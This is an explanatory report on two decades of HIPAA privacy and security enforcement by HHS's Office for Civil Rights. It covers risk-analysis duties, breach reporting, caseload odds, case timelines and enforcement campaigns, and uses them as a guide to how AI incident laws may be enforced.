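# What two decades of health privacy enforcement suggest about how AI incident laws will be enforced

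## What is the US health privacy regime, and how does it penalize anyone?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US law behind the main federal rules on medical privacy. It allowed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set standards for how health organizations protect information about identifiable people. Those standards are now the Privacy Rule, the Security Rule and the Breach Notification Rule. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces all three. It investigates complaints and reported breaches, negotiates settlements and, if negotiation fails, imposes fines.

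### Who must comply, and since when

The rules bind only covered entities and their business associates. A covered entity is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data from one format to another) or a provider that sends health information electronically for purposes such as billing an insurer. In practice, this includes most US providers (Miller, 2010, *Sharing clinical research data in the United States*). A business associate is a vendor, such as a billing company, that handles protected health information for a covered entity, or a subcontractor that handles the same information.

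Protected health information means individually identifiable health information that these organizations hold or transmit, on paper or electronically. It excludes some records, such as a hospital's personnel files. If an organization outside the covered categories leaks a patient's diagnosis, OCR has no case against it, though the Federal Trade Commission enforces similar breach rules for vendors of personal health records.

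The three rules arrived over six years, on dates given in HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024. Most covered entities had to comply with the Privacy Rule by April 14, 2003. The rule forbids them to use or disclose protected health information except as it permits or requires, and it gives patients rights over that information, including a right to see their own records. HHS still revises the rule, and the latest changes take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit agency. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the changes include a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records.

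The Security Rule followed on April 20, 2005. It covers only electronic information and requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards, such as staff training, locks and encryption. HHS proposed a major overhaul of the rule in December 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports a year's delay, and *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), from the law firm Clark Hill, notes that even the new date is a planning estimate. The existing rule applies until HHS finishes the overhaul.

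The Breach Notification Rule, which Congress ordered in the HITECH Act of 2009, applies to breaches on or after September 23 of that year. The Act also strengthened the other two rules. Since September 23, 2013, vendors known as business associates have been directly liable for violations of the Security Rule and of parts of the Privacy Rule, so OCR can pursue the vendor as well as the clinic or insurer that hired it.

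### The duty to analyze risk

HHS guidance calls risk analysis "foundational" to the Security Rule. The rule's text, reproduced in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the dangers to an organization's electronic health information and the weaknesses in how it is protected. The assessment has to consider the information's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that unauthorized people can't get at the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority. Availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it. A ransomware attack, in which intruders encrypt an organization's files and demand payment to unlock them, threatens availability and can shut down a clinic even if nobody reads a patient's chart.

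Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported such an attack in July 2017. Ransomware had infected nine workstations and two servers, affecting the information of 10,229 people. OCR investigated and concluded, among other things, that the practice had potentially failed to conduct a compliant risk analysis. The HHS guidance describes roughly what a compliant analysis would have involved.

A clinic like this one has to start by finding its data. The analysis must cover all the electronic health information that the clinic creates, receives, maintains or transmits, including what is on workstations, servers, laptops, phones and backup disks, and whatever a billing company holds on the clinic's behalf. A surgeon's folder of patient photographs on a home computer would count.

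The clinic next records the threats and vulnerabilities it can reasonably anticipate. The guidance distinguishes between the two. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a server without the latest security updates. A threat is the potential for someone or something to exploit that weakness or trigger it by accident. Examples include a criminal using ransomware, an employee deleting the wrong folder, and a flood. The clinic also records the protections it already has and whether they work as intended.

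Then the clinic estimates, for each pairing of threat and vulnerability, how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The level of risk depends on both estimates. The guidance suggests that an organization might average them, so that a likely attack on an unpatched server holding every patient's chart would rank near the top, and a flood in a dry town near the bottom. The clinic records the level of each risk and the corrective actions to be taken in a document, which it should revisit after a security incident, a change of ownership or the arrival of new technology.

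Reducing the listed risks is a separate duty, called risk management. The Security Rule requires measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level." A clinic that identifies an unpatched server but leaves it unpatched may have satisfied the first duty while violating the second. OCR found that the South Dakota practice had violated both. It also found that the practice had failed to regularly review records of activity on its systems and lacked procedures for handling security incidents.

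What counts as reasonable depends on the organization. When choosing safeguards, a clinic must consider its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. Some safeguards, including encryption of stored data, are "addressable," which means a clinic may decide against one only if it documents why the safeguard would not be reasonable in its circumstances and adopts an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The clinic's risk analysis provides the reasons for any such decision, and without that analysis the clinic has little to support its other choices either.

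### Why a document can exist and still fail

The Security Rule doesn't specify a method, format or frequency for the analysis. HHS says some organizations do it every year and others every few years. This flexibility lets a small practice do a simpler analysis than a hospital chain would need. But it also means that no template guarantees compliance, and HHS says this explicitly about the outside frameworks it lists as resources. The clinic decides what "accurate and thorough" requires, and it may not learn whether OCR agrees until an investigator asks for the file after a breach.

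One common mistake is to submit a gap analysis, a checklist that compares an organization's safeguards with the clauses of the Security Rule, instead of a risk analysis. HHS's *Risk Analyses vs. Gap Analyses* (2018), a newsletter for the industry, includes a sample checklist whose row for risk management lists policies as 100% documented, 50% implemented, and "Not Compliant." That is useful, but the row doesn't identify which data is exposed, to what threat, or how bad the result would be, so OCR warned that a checklist of this kind may not satisfy the duty to analyze risk. If an organization does submit a risk analysis but leaves out an expected element, such as the likelihood of each threat, OCR may ask for further proof that it did the work.

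Mondaq's *The Continuing Disconnect Between the Health Care Industry and OCR* (2018), written by lawyers who represent organizations under investigation, reports that OCR frequently rejected analyses for which their clients had paid consultants, including Big Four accounting firms, hundreds of thousands of dollars. The lawyers blamed HHS for at least part of the confusion. They are advocates describing their own cases, and their clients were presumably already in trouble, so the complaint doesn't establish how often OCR rejects a serious effort. It does fit with OCR's decision that same spring to explain the difference between the two documents.

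### Reporting a breach

A breach is generally a use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the security or privacy of protected health information. Any impermissible use or disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the organization shows a low probability that the information was compromised. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* lists four factors the organization must weigh: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organization has since reduced the risk. This assessment examines a single past event and is separate from the risk analysis under the Security Rule.

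The duty to notify has exceptions for honest mistakes, such as when an employee opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing their job and does not use or share the information further. A more important exemption in practice is that the duty covers only "unsecured" information, so an organization that loses a laptop encrypted to the standard HHS specifies does not have to tell anyone.

For everything else, the clinic must notify the affected people without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. If the breach happened at a vendor, the vendor must tell the clinic within 60 days of discovering it, and the clinic remains responsible for making sure that patients hear about it.

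The number of people affected by a breach determines when the clinic must report it to the government. Under the current text of eCFR's *Notification to the Secretary*, the clinic must report a breach involving 500 or more people to HHS at the same time as it notifies the patients. It must log smaller breaches and report them within 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also alert prominent local media.

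The HITECH Act also requires HHS to post on its website a list of organizations that had large breaches, meaning those that affected 500 or more people, as the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) explains. In 2024 OCR opened an investigation into every reported breach of that size, but into only some of the smaller ones. The South Dakota practice's breach affected 10,229 people, and the practice's own report started the case.

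### From complaint to penalty

OCR's investigations mainly begin with either a complaint, usually from a patient, or a compliance review, which OCR opens on its own initiative. Most compliance reviews follow a breach report, but some follow a news story or a referral from another agency. The HITECH Act also requires periodic audits, which would let OCR find problems before they cause a breach, but OCR started none in 2024 because it lacked the money.

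Many cases never reach an investigation. OCR closes a complaint at intake if HIPAA doesn't cover the organization, if the conduct would not violate the rules, or if the complaint comes more than 180 days after the person filing it knew or should have known of the problem. OCR can waive that limit for good cause. In other cases it offers technical assistance, which means explaining the rules to the organization, and takes no further action.

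If OCR investigates, it can demand documents, interview witnesses and visit the site, and the organization has a legal duty to cooperate. OCR may also refer possible crimes to the Department of Justice. In some investigations, OCR doesn't find enough evidence of a violation. When it does find a problem, it generally first seeks corrective action, which means the organization fixes its policies, training or safeguards, sends proof, and pays nothing. According to HHS's *Enforcement Data*, OCR may require no specific corrective action if the organization fixed the problem during the investigation or in the 60 days before it reported the breach.

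The resolution agreement is the first step that involves money. OCR typically seeks one when it sees signs of willful neglect (roughly, knowing or reckless disregard of the rules) or when the nature and scope of the failings warrant more than a promise to improve. OCR tells the organization that it is prepared to impose a fine and offers to settle for a percentage of it. The organization pays without admitting liability, so HHS describes the violations in these cases as "potential."

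Most agreements include a corrective action plan, which OCR monitors, usually for one to three years. The South Dakota practice settled in May 2024 for $500,000. Its plan began with the accurate and thorough risk analysis that OCR had found missing, followed by a plan to manage the risks, written policies, and steps to distribute those policies and train staff on them.

An organization that won't settle, or that breaks its agreement, faces a civil money penalty. OCR sends a notice of the violations it proposes to find and the amount it intends to impose. The organization then has 90 days to request a hearing, or OCR's determination becomes final. At the hearing, according to HHS, an administrative law judge within the department decides whether the evidence supports the penalty. Providence Medical Institute, a California physicians' group that ransomware hit three times in early 2018, waived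 its hearing, and OCR fined it $240,000 in July 2024. The money from these penalties goes to the US Treasury, and the person who complained gets none of it.

### Who else can sue

Private parties cannot sue under HIPAA for damages or a court order, as Miller explains, citing a 2006 federal appeals court decision, *Acara v. Banks*. Patients may still have claims under state law, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in place.

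Since 2009, the HITECH Act has let state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce HIPAA by suing in federal court on behalf of residents. They can seek damages or an order to stop the violations, and HHS asks for at least 48 hours' notice where feasible. The sums under HIPAA itself are small. The Center for Public Integrity puts the limits at $100 per violation and $25,000 per calendar year.

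But an attorney general can add claims under state law to the same suit. Connecticut did this in January 2010, when it sued the insurer Health Net over a breach involving 446,000 enrollees. According to Ropes & Gray's *New HIPAA Enforcement Authority* (2010), the complaint alleged security failures under HIPAA and separately claimed that Health Net had violated the state's unfair trade practices law by unreasonably delaying disclosure of the breach.

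### Why compare it with AI incident laws

The new laws on AI incidents have a similar structure. They combine some duty to assess and document risk with a duty to report incidents, and they rely on a regulator that mostly acts afterwards. A company writing an AI risk assessment today is in much the same position as the clinic, because it has to guess what an official will think of the document after an incident. The AI laws have had little time to produce cases, but OCR has been enforcing HIPAA's privacy rules since 2003, and its published settlements and penalties show which failures a regulator with these powers chose to punish.

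## How does an incident become a penalty case, how often and how fast?

Incidents usually don't become penalty cases. OCR closed about 29,000 complaints and compliance reviews in 2024, and 22 of them ended with an organization paying money. The odds of a payment depend heavily on how OCR learns of the problem. They are tiny for a patient's complaint and much higher, though still low, for a large breach that an organization reports itself. Payments typically come more than five years after the report or complaint.

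### The odds in 2024

Complaints make up nearly all of the caseload. HHS counted 30,256 new ones in 2024, on top of 2,955 left over from earlier years, and OCR resolved 28,228. It closed 62% of these at intake and another 33% by giving technical assistance instead of investigating. It investigated the other 1,370, about 5%. OCR found too little evidence of a violation in 704 of them and required corrective action in 663. Nine complaints led to a payment, about one in 150 of those investigated and one in 3,100 of those resolved.

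OCR also closed 797 compliance reviews, 785 of which began with a breach report. The organization took corrective action in 84% of the reviews. OCR found too little evidence of a violation in 6%, compared with 51% of complaint investigations. The gap makes sense because an organization that reports a breach has already conceded that something went wrong, while a patient who complains may be mistaken or unable to prove it. Thirteen reviews (about 1.6%) ended in a payment.

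A closed review was therefore about 50 times as likely to end in a payment as a closed complaint. Both rates are rough because they compare payments with everything else OCR closed that year instead of following one year's incidents to the end. Nine of the 13 reviews that ended in payment had opened in 2019 or earlier, when OCR had fewer large breaches to handle. Reports of such breaches rose 87% between 2016 and 2022, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). The true odds of a payment for a breach from those years could be somewhat higher or lower than one in 61.

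HHS's report to Congress also gives two figures for the number of reviews OCR opened in 2024. The text gives 730, which matches the breakdown by cause beside it. A table of five-year trends gives 797, which is the number OCR closed, so someone probably copied the wrong figure. Reviews fell by almost 6% from the year before if 730 is correct, but rose 3% if 797 is. The lower figure fits better with OCR's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, which records a 9% fall in large breaches.

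### How OCR finds its cases

OCR reviews every reported breach that affects 500 or more people, and it opened 663 of these reviews in 2024. It opened only two reviews of smaller breaches that year. In 2022, it received 64,592 breach reports, nearly all of them about smaller breaches, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. A clinic that reports a breach affecting fewer than 500 people is therefore very unlikely to hear from an investigator unless somebody complains.

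OCR opened the remaining 65 reviews because of news stories, several complaints about the same organization or practice, and other leads. If a hospital reports a breach and OCR learns that a vendor caused it, OCR may also open a review of the vendor. When an incident is big enough, OCR doesn't always wait for a breach report. In March 2024 it publicly announced an investigation into the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, and the next month it was still addressing whether the company had filed a breach report in its posted questions and answers.

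The appendix to HHS's report describes how each of the 22 paid cases began. Twelve started with the organization's own breach report, nine with a complaint and one with media coverage. The 13 compliance reviews also brought in most of the money, about $8.8 million of $9.9 million. (The appendix lists one complaint case, Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, at $2.5 million, but HHS's totals add up only if Cascade paid $250,000.)

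Six of the nine complaints came from people who had trouble getting medical records, and two of those six were repeat complaints. In May 2019 a patient of Gums Dental Care, a solo practice in Maryland, complained that it hadn't given her complete copies of her own and her children's records. OCR explained the access rules to the practice and closed the file. She complained again in August because she still didn't have the records, and this time OCR investigated and eventually fined the practice. OCR also sent Oregon Health and Science University a letter after a first complaint and fined it after a second. OCR closes a third of all complaints with this kind of technical assistance and without a fine, but the assistance also serves as a warning, and ignoring it seems to be one of the more reliable ways for a small dispute to become a penalty case.

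Two of the other complaints exposed security failures. OCR learned from a complaint in May 2017 of a ransomware attack on Cascade that affected 291,000 people. In November 2018, someone complained that health information was unsecured on the internet. Inmediata, a clearinghouse in Puerto Rico, had left the records of more than 1.5 million people exposed. It notified HHS and the people affected only after OCR had begun investigating. OCR learned of a security incident at Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, from the news.

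So staying quiet about a breach doesn't reliably keep OCR away. But nobody knows how many unreported breaches no patient or journalist noticed, so this record can't show whether reporting is safer for an organization that cares only about penalties. OCR reviews every large breach that is reported, but a payment is unlikely.

### The audits that should have come first

Since February 2010, the HITECH Act has required periodic audits that don't depend on an incident or a complaint. But OCR has audited few organizations, with long gaps between rounds.

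A pilot round of audits in 2011 and 2012 covered 115 organizations. In 2013 the inspector general's office criticized OCR for not assessing the risks or setting priorities for the audits it was required to conduct. OCR replied that Congress had appropriated no money for a permanent program and that the pilot's funds were gone, according to HealthExec's *OIG*, a trade news report.

In the next round, in 2016 and 2017, OCR audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates by reviewing documents, without visiting. It had also planned a smaller number of full on-site inspections, but as of June 2024 it had completed only these desk audits. OCR's published audit protocol has 180 elements, and the desk audits checked at most eight of them. Two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. None concerned the physical and technical safeguards that keep intruders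 out of a system, or whether former employees could still log in.

OCR identified more than 70 audited organizations with serious compliance problems but opened compliance reviews of only three. An organization that did badly in an audit had about a 4% chance of a formal review, while one that reported a breach of 500 records was certain to get one. In November 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that OCR's oversight of the audit program hadn't been effective at improving cybersecurity, and recommended that OCR make sure organizations corrected the deficiencies it found.

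OCR rejected that recommendation. It argued that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, that demanding timely repairs might discourage organizations from taking part, and that it lacked the staff to pursue every deficiency. It also noted that it can't compel an organization to sign a corrective action plan if the organization chooses to pay a penalty instead. OCR has asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that organizations must still follow the rules after paying a penalty, which is true but doesn't address the staff shortage. It closed the recommendation as unimplemented on July 15, 2026, and lists the other three, including one to check physical and technical safeguards, as implemented.

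Audits seem to have resumed on a small scale. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway* reports that a round covering 50 organizations began in December 2024, according to Tim Noonan, OCR's deputy director for health information privacy. The round focuses on the Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. HHS also described it as "initiated" on a web page last reviewed that month. Yet HHS told Congress that OCR had started no audits in 2024. Perhaps OCR chose the organizations in December and counted the audits as starting later, but HHS hasn't publicly explained the difference. In September 2026, the HHS page still said that a report on the findings would follow once the audits were complete. In 2024 alone, OCR opened 13 times as many reviews over large breaches as the 50 audits planned for this round.

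### How long a case takes

The appendix gives usable dates for 20 of the 22 paid cases. The table below shows how long each took, from the breach report, complaint or opening of the review to the settlement or final penalty. The median is about five years and four months. Twelve of the 20 took more than five years.

| Organization | What started the case | Start | Resolved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
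| Holy Redeemer Hospital | Complaint | Sept. 2023 | Sept. 2024 | 12 |
| Elgon Information Systems | Breach report | June 2023 | Nov. 2024 | 17 |
| Northeast Surgical Group | Breach report | March 2023 | Nov. 2024 | 20 |
| Bryan County Ambulance Authority | Breach report | May 2022 | July 2024 | 26 |
| Virtual Private Network Solutions | Breach report | Dec. 2021 | Nov. 2024 | 35 |
| West Caldwell Care Center | Complaint | May 2020 | Jan. 2024 | 44 |
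| Oregon Health and Science University | Second complaint | Jan. 2021 | Dec. 2024 | 47 |
| American Medical Response | Complaint | July 2019 | Jan. 2024 | 54 |
| Solara Medical Supplies | Breach report | Nov. 2019 | Dec. 2024 | 61 |
| Gums Dental Care | Second complaint | Aug. 2019 | Oct. 2024 | 62 |
| Gulf Coast Pain Management | Breach report | April 2019 | Sept. 2024 | 65 |
| Inmediata | Complaint | Nov. 2018 | Aug. 2024 | 69 |
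| USR Holdings | Breach report | Feb. 2019 | Dec. 2024 | 70 |
| Warby Parker | Breach report | Dec. 2018 | Dec. 2024 | 72 |
| Health Fitness | Breach report | Oct. 2018 | Dec. 2024 | 74 |
| Providence Medical Institute | Breach report | April 2018 | July 2024 | 75 |
| Heritage Valley Health System | Media reports | Oct. 2017 | Feb. 2024 | 76 |
| Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota | Breach report | July 2017 | May 2024 | 82 |
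| Cascade Eye and Skin Centers | Complaint | May 2017 | June 2024 | 85 |
| Children's Hospital Colorado | Breach report | 2017 | Sept. 2024 | 81 to 92 |

A few of these cases could be timed from a different date. Children's Hospital Colorado reported breaches in 2017 and 2020, and the two cases with repeat complaints could be timed from the first complaint instead of the second. Changing any of these choices moves the median by only about two months.

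In four of the five quickest cases, the only violation OCR identified was a missing or inadequate risk analysis, and those four took 17 to 35 months. But the case against Health Fitness, a wellness company, took 74 months with the same single finding. The 2024 list also leaves out slower cases that began in 2023, because they were still open when 2024 ended. OCR may have become faster with simple cases, but we can't tell from one year's list.

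Almost all of the time is spent on investigation and negotiation, before OCR proposes a penalty. For six organizations that were fined in 2024 and waived their right to a hearing, OCR's final decision came one to four months after its notice of the proposed penalty. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* describes the process as "spurts of action followed by quiet periods." The four disputes over a copy of someone's medical records that have dates took between 44 and 62 months, even though such disputes would seem to need less investigation than a cyberattack.

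Delay also affects security. Warby Parker, the eyewear retailer, told OCR in December 2018 that intruders had entered customer accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. It reported similar attacks in April 2020 and June 2022, while the first case was still unresolved. Children's Hospital Colorado also had a second breach years before OCR resolved the first case. A penalty imposed in 2024 can't have prompted an organization to fix its systems in 2020, although the investigation might have.

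Recent settlements look much the same. OSF Healthcare System, in Illinois, discovered ransomware in its files in April 2021. The attacker had taken information about 53,907 people. OSF filed its breach report in October, about six months after the discovery and four months past the rule's 60-day limit. HHS announced a settlement on July 29, 2026, nearly five years after the report, and OSF paid $552,250. The potential violations OCR identified included late notice to patients and to HHS. OCR will monitor OSF's repairs for two more years, until roughly seven years after the attack.

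Lehigh Valley Health Network's case was somewhat quicker. Attackers struck in February 2023, and OCR announced a settlement on October 29, 2026, about 44 months later. For a large incident, OCR's penalty may be the last of several. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, notes that the network had already settled a class action over the same attack. Inmediata had settled with 33 states before it settled with OCR, and OCR decided that a separate corrective action plan was unnecessary because the states' agreement already covered the repairs.

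### Why it is so slow

OCR blames its workload, with some justification. In a letter that the HHS Office of Inspector General published with its audit, OCR reported that it had 130 investigators in fiscal year 2010 and 91 in 2023, after a low of 60 in 2022. Over the same period, annual complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from about 88 per investigator to about 510. These totals include civil rights complaints, which the same staff handle, so they overstate the growth in health privacy work. Large breach reports have also increased, from around 200 a year in 2010 and 2011 to more than 700 a year recently, by The HIPAA Journal's count.

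The backlog grew during 2024. OCR began the year with 2,955 open complaints and received about 2,000 more than it resolved, so it may have ended the year with nearly 5,000. (The exact number is uncertain, because OCR removes a complaint from its count when it merges it into an existing investigation.)

OCR told the inspector general's office that negotiating a settlement or starting formal enforcement takes so many resources that doing so for every deficient organization would hinder other essential investigations. HHS states that OCR may drop a case if the organization has taken steps to comply and OCR's staff would be more useful elsewhere, or if state authorities have already resolved it. An organization that fixes the problem early therefore gives OCR a reason to close the case, which probably helps explain why so few reviews end in payment.

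HIPAA's enforcement regulations give OCR six years from a violation to begin a penalty action. In at least two of the 2024 cases, OCR seems to have used nearly all of that time. Ransomware hit Providence Medical Institute in February and March 2018, and OCR issued its notice of a proposed penalty in March 2024. The intrusions at Warby Parker began on September 25, 2018, and OCR's notice followed in September 2024. Two cases don't prove that the deadline determines when OCR acts, but an office with too much work has an obvious reason to deal first with the cases closest to the deadline.

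The deadline is somewhat flexible, since several settlements in the table came more than six years after the incident. This is possibly because a missing risk analysis can remain a violation until someone does the analysis, so the deadline isn't simply counted from the day of the attack.

OCR's capacity has been under further strain since 2024. Staff cuts in spring 2025 affected its New York and California teams, which former director Melanie Fontes Rainer called "heavy contributors to HIPAA compliance," according to the trade newsletter Report on Patient Privacy (2025). The New York team had closed the Warby Parker investigation and negotiated a $4.75 million settlement with Montefiore Medical Center.

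In May 2026 OCR had 116 full-time staff of all kinds and a budget for 144, according to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Announces Restructuring of Office for Civil Rights*. The restructuring created a separate division for health privacy and cybersecurity, and HHS said it would involve no further job cuts. The article also reports that OCR has become much slower to verify and publish breach reports, even allowing for a long government shutdown in 2025. The article suggests that privacy investigations have therefore become a lower priority, but this is a guess based on one indicator. A larger budget looks unlikely, since the administration has proposed cutting HHS's discretionary funding by 12.5% for 2027, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027*.

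Fewer cases now end in a settlement or penalty. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) reported in August that the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. OCR announced at least eight in 2026 through the end of October, well short of the 22 paid cases in 2024. Four of the eight were announced together, over ransomware attacks that affected 427,000 people, and brought in $1,165,000, according to *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities* (Lopez). Even if OCR returned to its 2024 pace, a hospital that reported a breach in November 2026 and waited the median time would settle in about March 2032.

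## How have the targets of enforcement changed since 2003?

OCR collected no money in its first five years of enforcing the Privacy Rule. It then settled a handful of cases a year, moved on to multimillion-dollar settlements over large breaches, and since 2019 has relied on campaigns that each focus on one duty or one kind of attack. Oregon Health and Science University was a target in two of these periods. In 2016 it settled for $2.7 million over what HHS called "widespread HIPAA vulnerabilities." In December 2024 OCR fined it $200,000 for being slow to give a patient access to records.

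### The first settlements

The earliest entry in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a dated list of settlements and fines, is a July 16, 2008 settlement with Providence Health & Services. Two pharmacy chains also settled, CVS in January 2009 and Rite Aid in July 2010. The first formal fine on the list, in February 2011, went to Cignet Health, a provider in Maryland. The list has only seven cases through 2011, fewer than one for each year the rule had been in force.

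The HITECH Act of 2009 gave OCR higher fines and breach reports to work with. The number of cases rose slowly at first, probably because each one takes years. The list has five for 2012 and five for 2013. Alaska's state health department and the insurer WellPoint each paid $1.7 million.

Some of these cases were mainly about mishandled equipment or records rather than hacking. In 2013 a health plan settled over a breach involving a photocopier, and in 2014 another organization paid $800,000 in what HHS called a "medical records dumping case." By December 2014 OCR was also settling over unpatched software. Small breaches could lead to settlements too, and HHS announced the first one involving fewer than 500 patients on December 31, 2012.

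### The years of large settlements

OCR's annual totals from settlements and judgments peaked between 2016 and 2018. The law firm Quarles, in *OCR is Making a List, Checking it Twice* (2019), puts the 2018 total at $28.7 million, 22% above the next-highest year, 2016. That implies about $23.5 million for 2016.

The table gives totals for selected years. Totals marked "at least" are sums of the amounts in HHS's headlines and announcements, some of which give no figure. The 2018 total includes Cottage Health's $3 million because OCR announced it in February 2019 with its 2018 results.

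| Year | Cases | Total | Largest known payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2007 | 0 | $0 | None |
| 2012 | 5 | At least $4.7 million | Alaska's health department, $1.7 million |
| 2016 | 13 | About $23.5 million | Advocate Health Care, $5.55 million |
| 2018 | At least 10 | $28.7 million | Anthem, $16 million |
| 2019 | 10 | At least $12.1 million | Two payments of $3 million |
| 2020 | 19 | At least $12.8 million | A health insurer, $6.85 million |
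| 2021 | 14 | At least $5.2 million | A health insurer, $5.1 million |
| 2024 | 22 | $9.9 million | Solara Medical Supplies, $3 million |
| 2026, to October | 10 | At least $3.1 million | Lehigh Valley Health Network, $800,000 |

The 2018 record depends on two cases. Anthem, an insurer, paid $16 million over what was then the largest health data breach. A judge also ordered a Texas cancer center to pay $4.3 million, but OCR lost that case on appeal in 2021. Without those two cases, the total for 2018 would be about $8.4 million, less than the 2024 total.

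The 2016 figure is better evidence that OCR once asked for more money, because no single case dominated that year and at least seven of the 13 organizations paid more than $1 million. The average payment fell from about $1.8 million in 2016 to $450,000 in 2024, and to roughly $350,000 in the 2026 cases with known sums.

The cases from these years covered a wide range of failures. One New York hospital paid $2.2 million for letting a television crew film patients without permission. Other organizations paid over stolen laptops, missing contracts with vendors, or research participants' data. HHS often drew a lesson from the case in its announcement, as in the April 2017 headline "No Business Associate Agreement? $31K Mistake."

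A history of similar failures could make a small breach expensive. In late 2019, an academic medical center in New York State agreed to pay $3 million after a thief took an unencrypted laptop with information about 43 patients. In 2010, OCR had investigated the center's loss of an unencrypted flash drive and given it technical assistance. The center reported losing another in 2013. Quarles called the sum extreme for 43 people, but thought the three incidents showed how seriously OCR took encryption.

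### A campaign about copies of records

The Right of Access Initiative, which enforces patients' right to their own records, began with a settlement in September 2019 and soon accounted for most cases, with 11 of 19 in 2020 and 12 of 14 in 2021. It had much less effect on the amount of money collected, since nearly all of the 2021 total came from one insurer that had exposed the data of more than 9.3 million people.

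These cases are easy to prove. The Privacy Rule gives an organization 30 days to provide the records, which it can extend once by another 30. A patient of Azul Vision, a California eye care company, asked for her records in January 2023, complained to OCR in April and received them in January 2025. The case depended on the dates of the request and the response. Azul Vision paid $50,000, according to HHS, and must now regularly send the department a list of access requests with the date of each request and reply.

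Azul Vision's settlement, announced in August 2026, was the 55th in the campaign. The 54th, which HHS announced in December 2025, was with Concentra, a Texas occupational health company. Concentra paid $112,500 after a man had made six requests for his information, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports in *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*. Concentra had already paid OCR $1,725,220 in a 2014 settlement, about 15 times as much.

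The campaign has slowed. OCR took two years to reach its first 20 cases, but eight months passed between the 54th and the 55th. But the violation will become easier to commit, because the revised Privacy Rule that Pennic describes halves the deadline to 15 days.

### Ransomware and risk analysis

OCR's other two campaigns concern security. The first ransomware settlement on HHS's list dates from October 2023. In July 2024, OCR announced its third, a $950,000 settlement with Heritage Valley. By then, reports of large breaches involving ransomware had risen 264% since 2018, according to *HHS Office for Civil Rights Settles HIPAA Security Rule Failures for $950,000* (2024). The number of ransomware settlements reached 20 in June 2026 and 21 in July, when HHS announced the OSF Healthcare settlement. Lehigh Valley's case in October also involved ransomware.

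OCR can't penalize an organization just for being hit by ransomware. It has to find a HIPAA rule that the organization broke, usually the duty to analyze risk, which OCR made the subject of its own campaign, the Risk Analysis Initiative, in 2024. Ransomware cases and risk analysis cases overlap heavily. In April 2025, for example, HHS presented a settlement with a small New York neurology practice as both its 12th ransomware case and its eighth risk analysis case. The practice paid $25,000 after an attack that may have affected 6,800 people, and HHS describes only one violation, the failure to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis.

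A case that HHS announced in February 2026 shows how little OCR needs to reach such a settlement. Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment provider in Illinois, had reported in March 2023 that a phishing attack let someone into an employee's email account, which held information about 1,980 patients. OCR again identified a single potential violation, the missing or inadequate risk analysis. HHS didn't claim that a better analysis would have stopped the phishing email, but the provider paid $103,000 to settle.

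The announcement called the case the 11th in the campaign, quoted OCR's director on the importance of risk analysis, and ended with eight security recommendations. HHS repeated nearly the same eight in its April, June and July announcements. Unlike the varied headlines of 2017, these releases repeat one point, and they reach thousands of organizations that OCR will never have the staff to investigate.

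HHS's latest published count put the Risk Analysis Initiative at 14 cases in June 2026. That number understates how often OCR finds fault with an organization's risk analysis. The count rose only from 11 in February to 13 in April, when HHS announced four settlements together, even though OCR had faulted the risk analysis in all four. The OSF announcement in July reports the same failing but gives no case number for the initiative. HHS hasn't explained in these announcements which cases it counts.

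The campaigns have also reached organizations that few people would consider part of health care. The 14th case concerned the employee health plan of Spencer Gifts, a retail chain, which paid $450,000 after ransomware potentially affected 10,023 people. One of the April settlements was with a Connecticut energy company's health plan, and OCR settled with an accounting firm in August 2025.

There's no sign that the largest breaches now bring the largest payments. Lehigh Valley made the largest known payment of 2026, $800,000, after attackers stole clinical photographs of patients and posted them online. Fisher, a health lawyer, called that amount relatively light and noted that the class action over the same attack had settled for $65 million.

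### From writing the analysis to acting on it

In *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), the law firm Sidley argues that the four April settlements show that OCR now checks whether an organization acted to fix the risks it found, as well as whether it documented them.

The corrective action plans provide the best evidence for this. Consociate, a benefits administrator that paid $225,000, has to make a complete inventory and run vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Unlike clinics that have never had a breach, organizations under these plans must also submit the scope and method of their analysis to OCR, revise their work until OCR approves it, and then produce a plan to manage the risks.

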